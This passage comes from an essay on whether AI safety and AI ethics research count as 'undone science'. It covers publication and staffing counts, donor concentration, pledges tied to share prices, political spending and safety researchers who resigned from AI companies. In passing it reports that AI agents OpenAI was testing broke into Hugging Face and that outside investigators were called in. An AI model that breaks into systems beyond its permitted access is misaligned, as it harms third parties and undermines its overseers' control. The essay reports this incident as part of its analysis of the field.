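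The largest total comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The three-conference count is 215 for 2019 to 2023, but ETO searched a far bigger collection of literature and deliberately used a very broad definition. ETO's *AI safety*, a page of statistics for 2019 to 2024, lists Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, among the ten companies with the most safety articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Much of this literature is probably about making ordinary AI products reliable. That work is useful, but it isn't what most people mean when they say AI safety is neglected.

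### How far apart the fields are

Growth in one kind of research might help to fill gaps in the other if the same people did both. Roytburg and Miller tested this by mapping co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in their collection. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

Other results in the same study make the divide look less stark. Just over half of these authors counted as mixed because their papers contained keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also found that a chain of up to five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random, a real but moderate gap. Pairs of ethics researchers were connected even less often, at 15.0%, which suggests that ethics is more like several scattered groups than a single camp.

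The study also warns that the links between the two fields depend on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 53% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from the network as a whole rather than the divide between safety and ethics.

### Five papers of nine, and 150 of 954

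*How much of ML research is about AI safety* also looked for connections between safety papers and organisations that specialise in the subject. It searched affiliations and acknowledgments for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to check the matches. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56%) had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose full text could be retrieved (16%) had one.

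Connected papers increased thirtyfold, while papers without a connection increased about two hundredfold, from 4 to 804, and account for 85% of the growth. The 2019 percentage is less reliable than the 2026 one, because a single paper would have moved it by 11 points. The team estimates that it missed about a tenth of affiliations, and correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to between 17% and 18%.

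These numbers are good evidence that safety research at the big conferences no longer comes mainly from a small circle of dedicated organisations and their grantees, but much weaker evidence about whether it depends on patrons. The list mixes companies, charities and university institutes, so a connection isn't necessarily a grant. A researcher with no recorded connection may still have entered the field through a course that a philanthropist paid for, or may be working on a problem that a company's researchers made popular. The classifier could also have included papers only loosely related to safety, which would enlarge the unconnected group.

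Papers that acknowledge philanthropic funding overwhelmingly credit Open Philanthropy, which appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers. The next most common philanthropic funder appears in 10.

### How many people work on it

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The estimate for 2022 was 400. The method was to list organisations and guess how many of their staff worked on safety.

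Readers of the analysis soon found problems. One, who worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff belonged in the count. Another pointed out that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and expected the total to be too low overall. The analysis also lists Apart Research, a technical group, twice, and includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are better known for work on present harms.

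80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, likewise puts the field at over a thousand people in 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017. But it also reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from one provider, BlueDot Impact, now have full-time safety jobs. Unless BlueDot taught almost everyone in the field, either the total is too low or the two figures use different definitions of a safety job. The total is also going out of date, since two organisations that train newcomers expected about 2,000 people to complete safety research fellowships in 2026.

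A newer estimate, from Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, covers only the companies. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (3.4%) worked full-time on safety. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI, where the 2025 list had counted 25. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired that many safety staff in six months, so most of the difference probably comes from different definitions of a safety job.

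Nobody seems to have made a similar headcount for present-harms research. The nearest substitute is Roytburg and Miller's collection of papers, in which 7,264 authors wrote only about ethics, 9,634 only about safety, and 3,792 about both. Most of them had just one paper in the collection, so these are counts of contributors to a field, a much larger group than the people who work in it full-time.

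### Too little compared with what?

These totals cannot show whether there is enough research, because that depends on what they are compared with. People who say that AI safety is neglected usually compare it with capabilities research, and by that comparison it looks small, at 3.4% of company staff or 8.3% of conference papers. But there is no agreed figure for what the share should be. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* says that it should be very high, then turns to the easier question of what it actually is.

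Safety's share of research would also rise sharply if the companies halved their capabilities research, even if no one did more safety research or solved any more safety problems. The direction of the trend depends on the measure. Safety's share of conference papers is rising, but 80,000 Hours reports that the AI industry is growing faster than the safety field in both money and staff. Both can be true because companies publish only some of their work.

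One could instead compare the research with the size of the risk. Whether 1,100 people are far too few or too many depends on how likely one thinks AI is to cause human extinction, and no count of papers or people will settle that. Present harms are easier to observe, but the comparison is still difficult. The AI Incident Database, a public record of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, gained 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 the year before. Papers on fairness and bias rose by 13%. However, the database draws heavily on English-language news, and many of the incidents don't involve bias. Some may require better enforcement more than research.

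The most useful comparison is between the research that has been published and the research that would be feasible and worth having. It is also the closest to the idea of undone science. The residents of Norco, for example, were asking for data on short bursts of pollution, not for a bigger share of chemistry research to go to air monitoring. Likewise, a safety researcher who can name an important, answerable question that nobody is studying has found a gap, whatever the ratio of safety research to capabilities research.

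This comparison also shows why more money might not help immediately. 80,000 Hours says that some safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants but remain hard to fill because few applicants have the skills employers want. The team that classified the conference papers concluded that the field should now focus more on the quality and variety of research and less on the number of papers.

### When part of a field stays undone

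AI safety as a whole is no longer "undone" in the simplest sense of having hardly anyone publish on it. Research on present harms stopped being undone in this sense earlier, since both of its specialist conferences date from 2018. Anyone who still calls either field undone has to be more specific about what is missing.

Control is a plausible candidate for undone science. It has nine conference papers, and in the 2025 headcount only 11 people work at organisations that specialise in it, compared with more than 120 for interpretability. Both counts are crude, because each paper and each organisation gets just one topic, but control is small by both measures. It may be small only because it is new, in which case it wouldn't meet the strict definition of undone science.

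Biological risk may have only three papers for a different reason. Some researchers would rather not publish details of how an AI system could help someone make a weapon, which in Gross's terms would be negative knowledge. The low count may therefore be partly deliberate.

Among present harms, fairness has a large literature, but that doesn't help a parent who wants to know whether months of conversation with a chatbot can damage a teenager's mental health. The published counts have no separate category for research on that question, so they can't show whether it is scarce.

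A topic can also become neglected again, as agent foundations' shrinking share of the research suggests. The three big conferences have accepted only 27 papers on agent foundations since 2019, and although the wider field has more people than ever, the theorists who work on this topic could have too few colleagues.

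## Whether wealthy patrons disqualify a field

The theorists who study agent foundations may be short of colleagues, but their field has no shortage of rich friends. Many people would say that this alone keeps AI safety from being undone science. Their argument runs:

1. Science goes undone because the people who want it lack power.
2. Money is power.
3. AI safety has money.
4. So AI safety is not undone science.

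The opening premise holds only under the strict definition of undone science. The loose definition includes research gaps whatever their cause, so a field can qualify even if the people who want the research are rich.

Another problem with the argument is timing. A donor who arrives in 2015 can help close a gap that opened in 2005 but, like the invented billionaire, can't change why it opened. So although a large budget is good evidence that a science is getting done, it is poor evidence about whether that science was once undone.

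### What the donors give

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, remains by far the largest donor. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

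Not all of this pays for research. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a separate figure for technical AI safety of $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, up from $46 million in 2024. More than half of the 2025 total therefore seems to have gone to other things, such as recruiting and training people.

The table uses Coefficient's own figures for its giving and, for other donors, estimates from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants.

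| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | over 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | about 30 | 50 to 60 |

Some of these estimates are crude. The bulletin's figure for Longview, which advises rich donors, is twice the growth in a running total over the first half of 2026. A few grants also appear twice, because some funders give through others. Still, the totals are roughly $500 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, so AI safety certainly has money.

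Very few people control this funding. Coefficient supplied about 70% of it in 2025, and most of Coefficient's money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its share is expected to fall to about 56% in 2026, partly because the OpenAI Foundation has started making grants. But that foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, so as the field becomes less dependent on a single fortune, it is becoming more dependent on the value of AI companies. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reports that other charities doubt the foundation's independence from OpenAI.

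The bulletin leaves out governments, which have spent less. The British government announced £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and its Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million over several years for its Safeguarded AI programme. Each of these sums is smaller than what Coefficient committed in August 2026. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that government AI safety institutes have also struggled to keep staff.

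### Pledges that depend on a share price

Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026, and its founders and staff may soon have far more to give than all the donors in the table. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), the company has put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Employees have also pledged stock worth about $23 billion, which the company will match with a larger amount of its own stock. TechCrunch valued the fund, pledges and match together at $156 billion when the shares traded at about $95. A few days later the price had fallen to $87.64 and the total to $144 billion.

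The seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the price set for the listing. Anthropic's filing describes these promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the latest private share price. The higher listing price raised the pledge's value by about 40% in less than a month, during which no one gave anything away.

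These sums don't belong in AI safety's budget. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund is for other things, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits and help for workers whom AI might displace. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that some global health and animal welfare charities hope for a share of the employees' money. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their stock until the spring of 2027, and most of the founders' shares may stay locked up for longer.

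Even if only 1% of the $144 billion went to AI safety, that would be $1.4 billion, or most of a year's giving at the 2026 rate. A 2026 description of the field as poor will probably become outdated.

### Rich compared with whom?

Four of the companies that build AI plan to spend more in a day than AI safety's donors expect to give in a year. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day.

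This comparison is easy to misuse because capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment, not research, and some of it, such as Amazon's warehouses, has little to do with AI. Dickens's rough ratio of 100 to 1 between capabilities and alignment is more relevant. Capital spending is better evidence of how much the companies stand to lose if somebody finds a reason to slow down. It also helps to explain why donors lost their influence over AI research in general. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, philanthropists once helped to build major AI research centres with hundreds of millions of dollars, but corporate and venture money now far exceeds theirs.

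AI safety looks well funded compared with other charitable causes. GiveWell, which directs donations to highly cost-effective charities, mostly in global health, committed $418 million in 2025 (*Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). AI safety's donors gave more than that in the same year. AI safety's expected total for 2026 is only about 0.3% of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025, by TechCrunch's count, but most charities aren't trying to change what scientists study. Volunteers sampled the air in Norco with buckets, whereas in 2026 Coefficient gave $160 million to one new alignment organisation, Resolution, led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving.

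Whether AI safety is the weaker party depends on whom it is competing with. A safety researcher who wants OpenAI to move computing power from new products to alignment faces an opponent with vastly more money. But the same researcher probably has the advantage over a small privacy group when both are trying to win a donor's grant or attract a graduate student to their field.

Whether a field counts as undone science depends on who controls the missing research. If AI companies control it because only they have the most advanced models, AI safety's donors are challengers despite their wealth. But if a university could do the research with a grant, the donors control much of it themselves.

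### What a grant can't buy

The claim that money is power is the weakest premise, because money buys only some of what research needs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes how Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Coefficient had awarded Redwood about $36.6 million the previous November, so a skilled team was available, but OpenAI decided whether to let the investigators in.

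Donors also struggle to match what companies pay. Berger wrote in the Coefficient Giving letter that some people it tries to recruit could earn millions a year doing safety work at big AI companies. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit lab EleutherAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had hired away staff at three or four times their previous pay.

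Psychedelic research faced a much harder obstacle, because for decades the main problem was the law. In 1970 the US Congress put LSD and psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, in the most restricted class of drugs. Research on people nearly stopped, and the drugs' reputation discouraged scientists from applying for permission. The revival depended heavily on private money. Johns Hopkins University opened a psychedelic research centre in 2019 with $17 million from donors who included the author and investor Tim Ferriss and a foundation set up by the hedge-fund manager Steven Cohen and his wife. In 2021 the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of US medical research, made its first grant in about fifty years for a trial of a classic psychedelic as a treatment.

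Donors such as the Cohens stepped in because public funders had stayed away, and that gap had political causes that predated the gifts. It would therefore be odd to treat their money as evidence that the research was never suppressed. Their support also did not guarantee good results. In 2024 American regulators declined to approve a therapy that used MDMA, another drug in the same legal class, and asked for a further trial.

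AI safety had the bad reputation but not the legal ban. Krueger recalled that academics long dismissed alignment as fringe, and Berger told Smith that people found his organisation's interest in the subject "really weird" when it began working on it. The Coefficient Giving letter says that very few philanthropists were thinking seriously about the risks when it began funding the field in 2015. Coefficient has an obvious interest in presenting itself as farsighted, but the nine safety papers at the main conferences in 2019 are consistent with its account.

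However, a donor can get around a bad reputation much more easily than a law. And a subject's low standing isn't always the result of power. Some academics may have thought in 2012 that nobody could do useful experiments on machines that didn't exist. If so, the early neglect of AI safety would meet the loose definition of undone science but not the strict one. The psychedelics case shows that a field can have rich patrons and still be undone science, but it does little to explain why alignment was neglected.

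### Solar power's useful friends

Hess's work on solar power deals with allies who have something to sell. In the United States, electric utilities had reason to resist rooftop panels, because households that generate their own electricity buy less of it. On their own, advocates of small-scale solar were too weak to overcome the utilities, but they gained allies in finance and technology, industries that could profit from leasing panels to households. Hess calls such help "countervailing industrial power", and because of it he advises movements to seek allies in neighbouring industries.

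Governments had been helping too. Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* traces solar's history from American and Japanese research programmes in the 1970s to German subsidies in the 2000s and Chinese mass production in the 2010s. Solar power had wealthy supporters for decades while it was challenging coal and gas, which is further evidence that a challenger doesn't have to be poor.

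The new allies had their own aims. Brookings (2018) observed that the solar industry had organised politically to promote its interests, and that what helped solar power in the short term wasn't always good for cutting emissions, or even for the growth of solar power. Advocates of small, locally owned solar power saw many more panels installed, but finance companies often owned them.

AI safety's funding raises more concern than solar's did. The banks and technology firms that helped solar advocates were not utilities, whereas much of the new money for AI safety comes from people who own shares in the companies that safety researchers want to restrain. That calls for close scrutiny, as it would have if utilities had paid for rooftop panels.

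### The Garland Fund and the NAACP

Sometimes a patron changes a movement's goals. Charles Garland was a young American heir who blamed private property for the world's unhappiness. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, persuaded him to give his money away, and in 1922 set up what became known as the Garland Fund to distribute it. One recipient was the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organisation, which had been campaigning against lynching and mob violence.

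After 1930 the NAACP shifted its attention to segregated schools. That campaign led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Supreme Court ruled school segregation unconstitutional. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis told Nonprofit Quarterly that the usual account of this history, in which a generous foundation and a brave organisation worked together, wasn't accurate, though she liked it too.

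Francis, in *The Price of Civil Rights*, argues that the fund used its financial leverage to redirect the NAACP away from its work against racial violence. She calls this "movement capture", in which a funder steers a movement's agenda away from what its members would have chosen. Even very well-meaning funders can do this, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Exploring the Problem of Black Movement Capture by White Dominated Philanthropy* (2019). The Forge, a magazine for community organisers, draws a milder lesson from the same history, which is that funders and movements influenced each other.

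Capture can happen even when the outcome is good. *Brown* was one of the great legal victories of the century, but people who feared lynching had wanted something else from the NAACP, and a victory over school segregation did not give it to them. Similarly, donors could pay for excellent AI safety research while the questions researchers would have chosen themselves went unstudied.

Francis had a great advantage over anyone who studies AI safety because she could compare the NAACP's agenda before and after the Garland Fund's money became important. The NAACP had already campaigned against lynching for years by then.

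### Have donors steered AI safety?

The closest equivalent in AI safety is agent foundations, which some researchers were already studying before the large grants began. Its share of safety papers has shrunk to almost nothing since 2020. Meanwhile, Coefficient Giving became the dominant donor and began to specify more precisely what research it wanted. Its letter reports that the organization published a detailed call for proposals on several priority research directions in early 2025, and that this helped it more than triple its technical safety grants.

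Both changes may have had the same cause, even though this looks like steering. The letter's stated reason for the call was that more capable AI had made experiments more useful for safety. Many researchers could have reached the same conclusion without a grant, and at least one participant in the debate about theoretical alignment blamed the slump in that work on the difficulty of applying it to language models. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that theorists wanted to continue their work but changed topic for the money.

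Coefficient has since become more directive. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its grantmakers says that staff have shifted towards developing projects and finding people to run them, because they hadn't received good applications to fill many critical gaps. They closed the call for proposals to free up staff for this work. Coefficient still takes general applications, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, so a researcher with an unfashionable idea can apply, but the call was a large and well-advertised route. Coefficient says that a typical grant now needs active approval from just one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute.

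Fast decisions by a few people help a field that needs to move quickly, but they are risky if those people share a blind spot. Berger recognizes this risk. The Coefficient Giving letter warns against a "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. It also describes Coefficient's approach to AI as diversified, with no single theory of how to make AI go well. These intentions are sensible, but Coefficient is poorly placed to judge whether it has followed them.

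There are better reasons to doubt that donors have captured the whole field. Most of the safety papers at the big conferences in 2026 had no recorded connection to a specialist safety organisation or funder. Donors also disagree with each other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, whose priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, and committees that could veto projects. Someone with a proposal on how to stop AI development could ask Tallinn's fund for money, though it gave only about a tenth as much as Coefficient in 2025.

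A funder that starts projects can also fill gaps that open applications would miss, because people only apply for grants to run organisations they have already thought of. If Resolution does alignment research that would not otherwise exist, Coefficient's initiative will have reduced the amount of undone science.

Donors may have had the influence that worries critics at an earlier stage, when they helped decide who would enter the field. In 2019 Coefficient, under its old name, made a first grant of $250,000 to the student project that became MATS, a training programme whose first cohort had five fellows. The programme now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. It is strange to ask what the field's members would have chosen without donors, since many of them would not have been members. This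 influence differs from capture in Francis's sense and would be harder to detect, because there is no earlier agenda to compare with the present one.

The source of the money raises another problem, because Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that, according to a spokesperson, the couple moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. When Smith mentioned the impression that Coefficient was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger replied that it was "definitely not" and said that it didn't have the same personal stakes as the other players. The transfer deals with personal profit, but if grants come to depend on AI shares, safety organisations will have more to spend when AI companies prosper.

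The Next Web argues that if AI shares crashed, the budget for checking AI systems would shrink just when the case for checking them grew stronger. A crash and a greater need for scrutiny might not coincide, but it would still be sensible for the field to have some funding that doesn't depend on share prices. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* also warns that the likely yearly giving is very uncertain because it depends on the valuations of two volatile companies.

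### The money on the other side

Some of AI safety's opponents are rich too, and they have spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates), started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among its biggest donors. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that its aims include punishing state lawmakers who push for AI rules.

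Supporters of stronger safeguards responded with their own network, Public First. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to an affiliated group, Public First Action, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million, and that the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries.

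The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of how voters saw the issue. In the contest that mattered most to both networks, the side that wanted more safety rules spent more, which doesn't fit the picture of a poor challenger facing a rich industry.

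Leading the Future didn't get much for its money either. The most it spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million, for a Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman had already told his staff he had no plans to give another $25 million. Political spending doesn't reliably bring power, at least when voters dislike the people doing it.

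Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats both networks as part of the same problem. It counts more than $180 million in political gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, and argues that they drown out ordinary voters. On this view, Anthropic and Andreessen are engaged in a dispute among elites that excludes the public. Frickel and colleagues noted that such disputes can help a challenger, but it isn't clear which challenger Anthropic is helping when it backs rules for its own industry.

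US officials have sometimes been openly hostile to safety rules. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". That October David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would favour it. A field has less power than its budget suggests when the government is unreceptive to its patrons. Britain's government, however, was funding AI safety research at the same time.

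Wealthy patrons don't always protect the small groups in their field. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, an advocacy group with three employees that had supported a California AI safety law. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home at dinner time, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the law, among other things. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics, and Calvin denied that Musk had funded Encode. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the subpoenas could impose legal costs that would burden a group of three but be negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

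Most of this political spending concerns rules rather than research, but it still bears on undone science because a law can require companies to test their models or to let outsiders examine them. Redwood's researchers had to wait for an invitation, and a legal right of access would have helped them more than another grant.

### What money changes

Rich patrons don't disqualify a field on the question of who asks for the research, because a public can include billionaires. But AI safety's advocates need to show that people would be asking for the research even if Moskovitz and Tuna had spent their fortune on something else.

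Who funds the research has no direct effect on who would benefit from it. If a method for supervising powerful AI systems prevented a catastrophe, people who had never heard of Coefficient would benefit as much as its donors. The benefit would be narrower if donors kept the results private, or if they favored research that makes products easier to sell over research that might show the products shouldn't exist.

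Money most changes the explanation for why the research is missing. In 2015 an alignment researcher could plausibly blame a lack of funding. By 2026 donors were looking for people to start organisations, and a proposal that still went unfunded might have been weak, or too far from what a few grantmakers had in mind. Anyone applying the strict definition now has to identify an obstacle that donors can't pay to remove. A well-funded researcher who is refused access to a company's unreleased models has a better claim to be doing undone science than a theorist who was turned down for a grant.

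## Whether champions inside AI companies disqualify a field

People who work at an AI company have the access that outside researchers lack. They can run experiments on a model months before its release, with computing power that few universities can afford, and many of them publish what they find. If AI safety research is missing because companies control the models, that control doesn't seem to prevent these employees from doing it.

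On a reassuring reading of the insiders' position, powerful institutions can't be blocking a science that they pay for and publish. If a Louisiana refinery had hired toxicologists to study its neighbours' illnesses and let them publish the results, the neighbours would have had much less to complain about. On a suspicious reading, a company does the safety research that suits it and leaves the rest undone. Shell monitored the air in Norco, but it measured long-term averages when residents wanted to know about short bursts of pollution.

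Companies could publish many safety papers under either reading, so we can't decide between the two by counting papers. The readings differ on what happens when an employee's research threatens a product or a launch date.

### What insiders can change

Scholars have long studied people who press for change at work, though mostly outside technology companies. In a 1995 article, Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully described "tempered radicals", who are committed both to their employer and to a cause that conflicts with its culture. Meyerson and Scully were in this position themselves, as feminists in business schools. Tempered radicals tend to aim for small wins, and they face constant pressure to adopt the organisation's language and eventually its priorities. In an AI company, one would expect them to achieve a series of modest improvements, start describing safety as product quality, and sometimes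 resign when the compromise becomes too uncomfortable.

In 1997, Wayne Santoro and Gail McGuire studied "institutional activists", movement participants who hold government posts and pursue the movement's goals through ordinary bureaucratic channels. The goals in their study were affirmative action and equal pay for jobs of comparable worth. Unlike protesters, officials can put a policy into effect themselves. If the same holds in AI companies, insiders should achieve most when they control a budget or a release decision, and little when they can only advise.

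In 2015, Scott Frickel, Rebekah Torcasso and Annika Anderson described "shadow mobilization", in which experts quietly help a movement through their professional work. Frickel had earlier written a history of geneticists who, around 1970, feared that industrial chemicals were damaging human genes. They founded a scientific society and promoted the testing of chemicals, mostly presenting this as science rather than politics. If AI researchers behave similarly, a lack of open protest is weak evidence of what they think, and the few who resign in public are a poor sample of the rest.

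None of this work treats an insider's presence as proof that the institution agrees. Insiders would not need to be tempered, or to work in the shadows, if everyone around them already shared their cause.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It made an unusually specific promise to give the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, spread over four years. That December, the team published an experiment in which a weak model supervised the training of a much stronger one. The stronger model outperformed its supervisor but did worse than it would have if trained on correct answers.

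Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never supplied the promised share. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members into its other research groups. Sam Altman, its chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

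OpenAI had let the team choose an important problem and publish on it, which supports the reassuring reading. But the team didn't control the computers, and from Santoro and McGuire's work one would expect that to cause trouble. Another possible explanation is that the team suffered more from a fight over leadership than from any objection to its research, since Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. The promise of computing power would have lost much of its value anyway, because it was a share of what OpenAI had in July 2023, and the company has added far more since.

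Leike later joined Anthropic, whose founders had also left OpenAI. People unhappy with safety at one AI company have often moved to another, so their departures haven't necessarily given the public more independent research.

### Coxon and Robinson

Jacob Coxon also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but in September 2026 he left the industry. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His resignation drew enormous attention, but it is weaker evidence about safety research than the publicity might suggest. Coxon did capabilities research, working on pretraining, in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake.

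In an interview for Mills's *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He left after only four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive unlikely, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

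MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that neither company responded immediately to the Associated Press. But Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. paddo's personal blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) quotes Amodei as agreeing with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Four days after the resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities.

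Oil refining companies don't usually answer their critics like this. Hubinger's reply is strong evidence that important research is incomplete, because he is responsible for that research. But it doesn't explain why the research is incomplete. Anthropic may give the problem too little time, or the problem may be so hard that nobody would have solved it by now. The strict definition of undone science doesn't cover research that is missing only because it is hard.

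David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and quit after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic that October, he blamed the company's culture, saying the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his criticism of "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing in scale as systems became more capable. OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

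Robinson's criticism points to a gap in research that shows in advance that a system won't fail. A company that learns by trial and error will do plenty of research on failures that have already happened, because it has to fix them, but it has less reason to do this slower work. Robinson wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants, where that work comes first. Still, press accounts of both resignations describe excessive haste, and neither man is reported to have left because a manager stopped a particular study.

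### Should they stay?

Some of the people who share Coxon's fears think they can do more good inside AI companies. Bengio (2026) asked them to reconsider in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He wrote that safety research "has been deprioritized" and that companies' safety efforts sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He granted that employees have real reasons to stay, since they have vastly more information and resources than the public. Bengio also had an interest in where they go, because he was recruiting for LawZero, his nonprofit in Montreal, to which the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

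The growth in conference papers is evidence against Bengio's claim that safety research has been "deprioritized", unless he means that it has fallen further behind capabilities. In his letter, he repeats Coxon's description of colleagues who accept the race as inevitable, "put their head down" and try to make their own part of it safe. These people have made a compromise similar to that of tempered radicals, but tempered radicals still hope to change the organisation.

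How much a researcher would lose by leaving depends on the research. A theorist can work as well at LawZero as at OpenAI. Someone who studies how unreleased models behave would lose access to them, and might have to wait for an invitation to study them again, as the outside investigators did after the Hugging Face break-in. Bengio's advice is therefore easier for the theorist to accept.

### Google and a paper on language models

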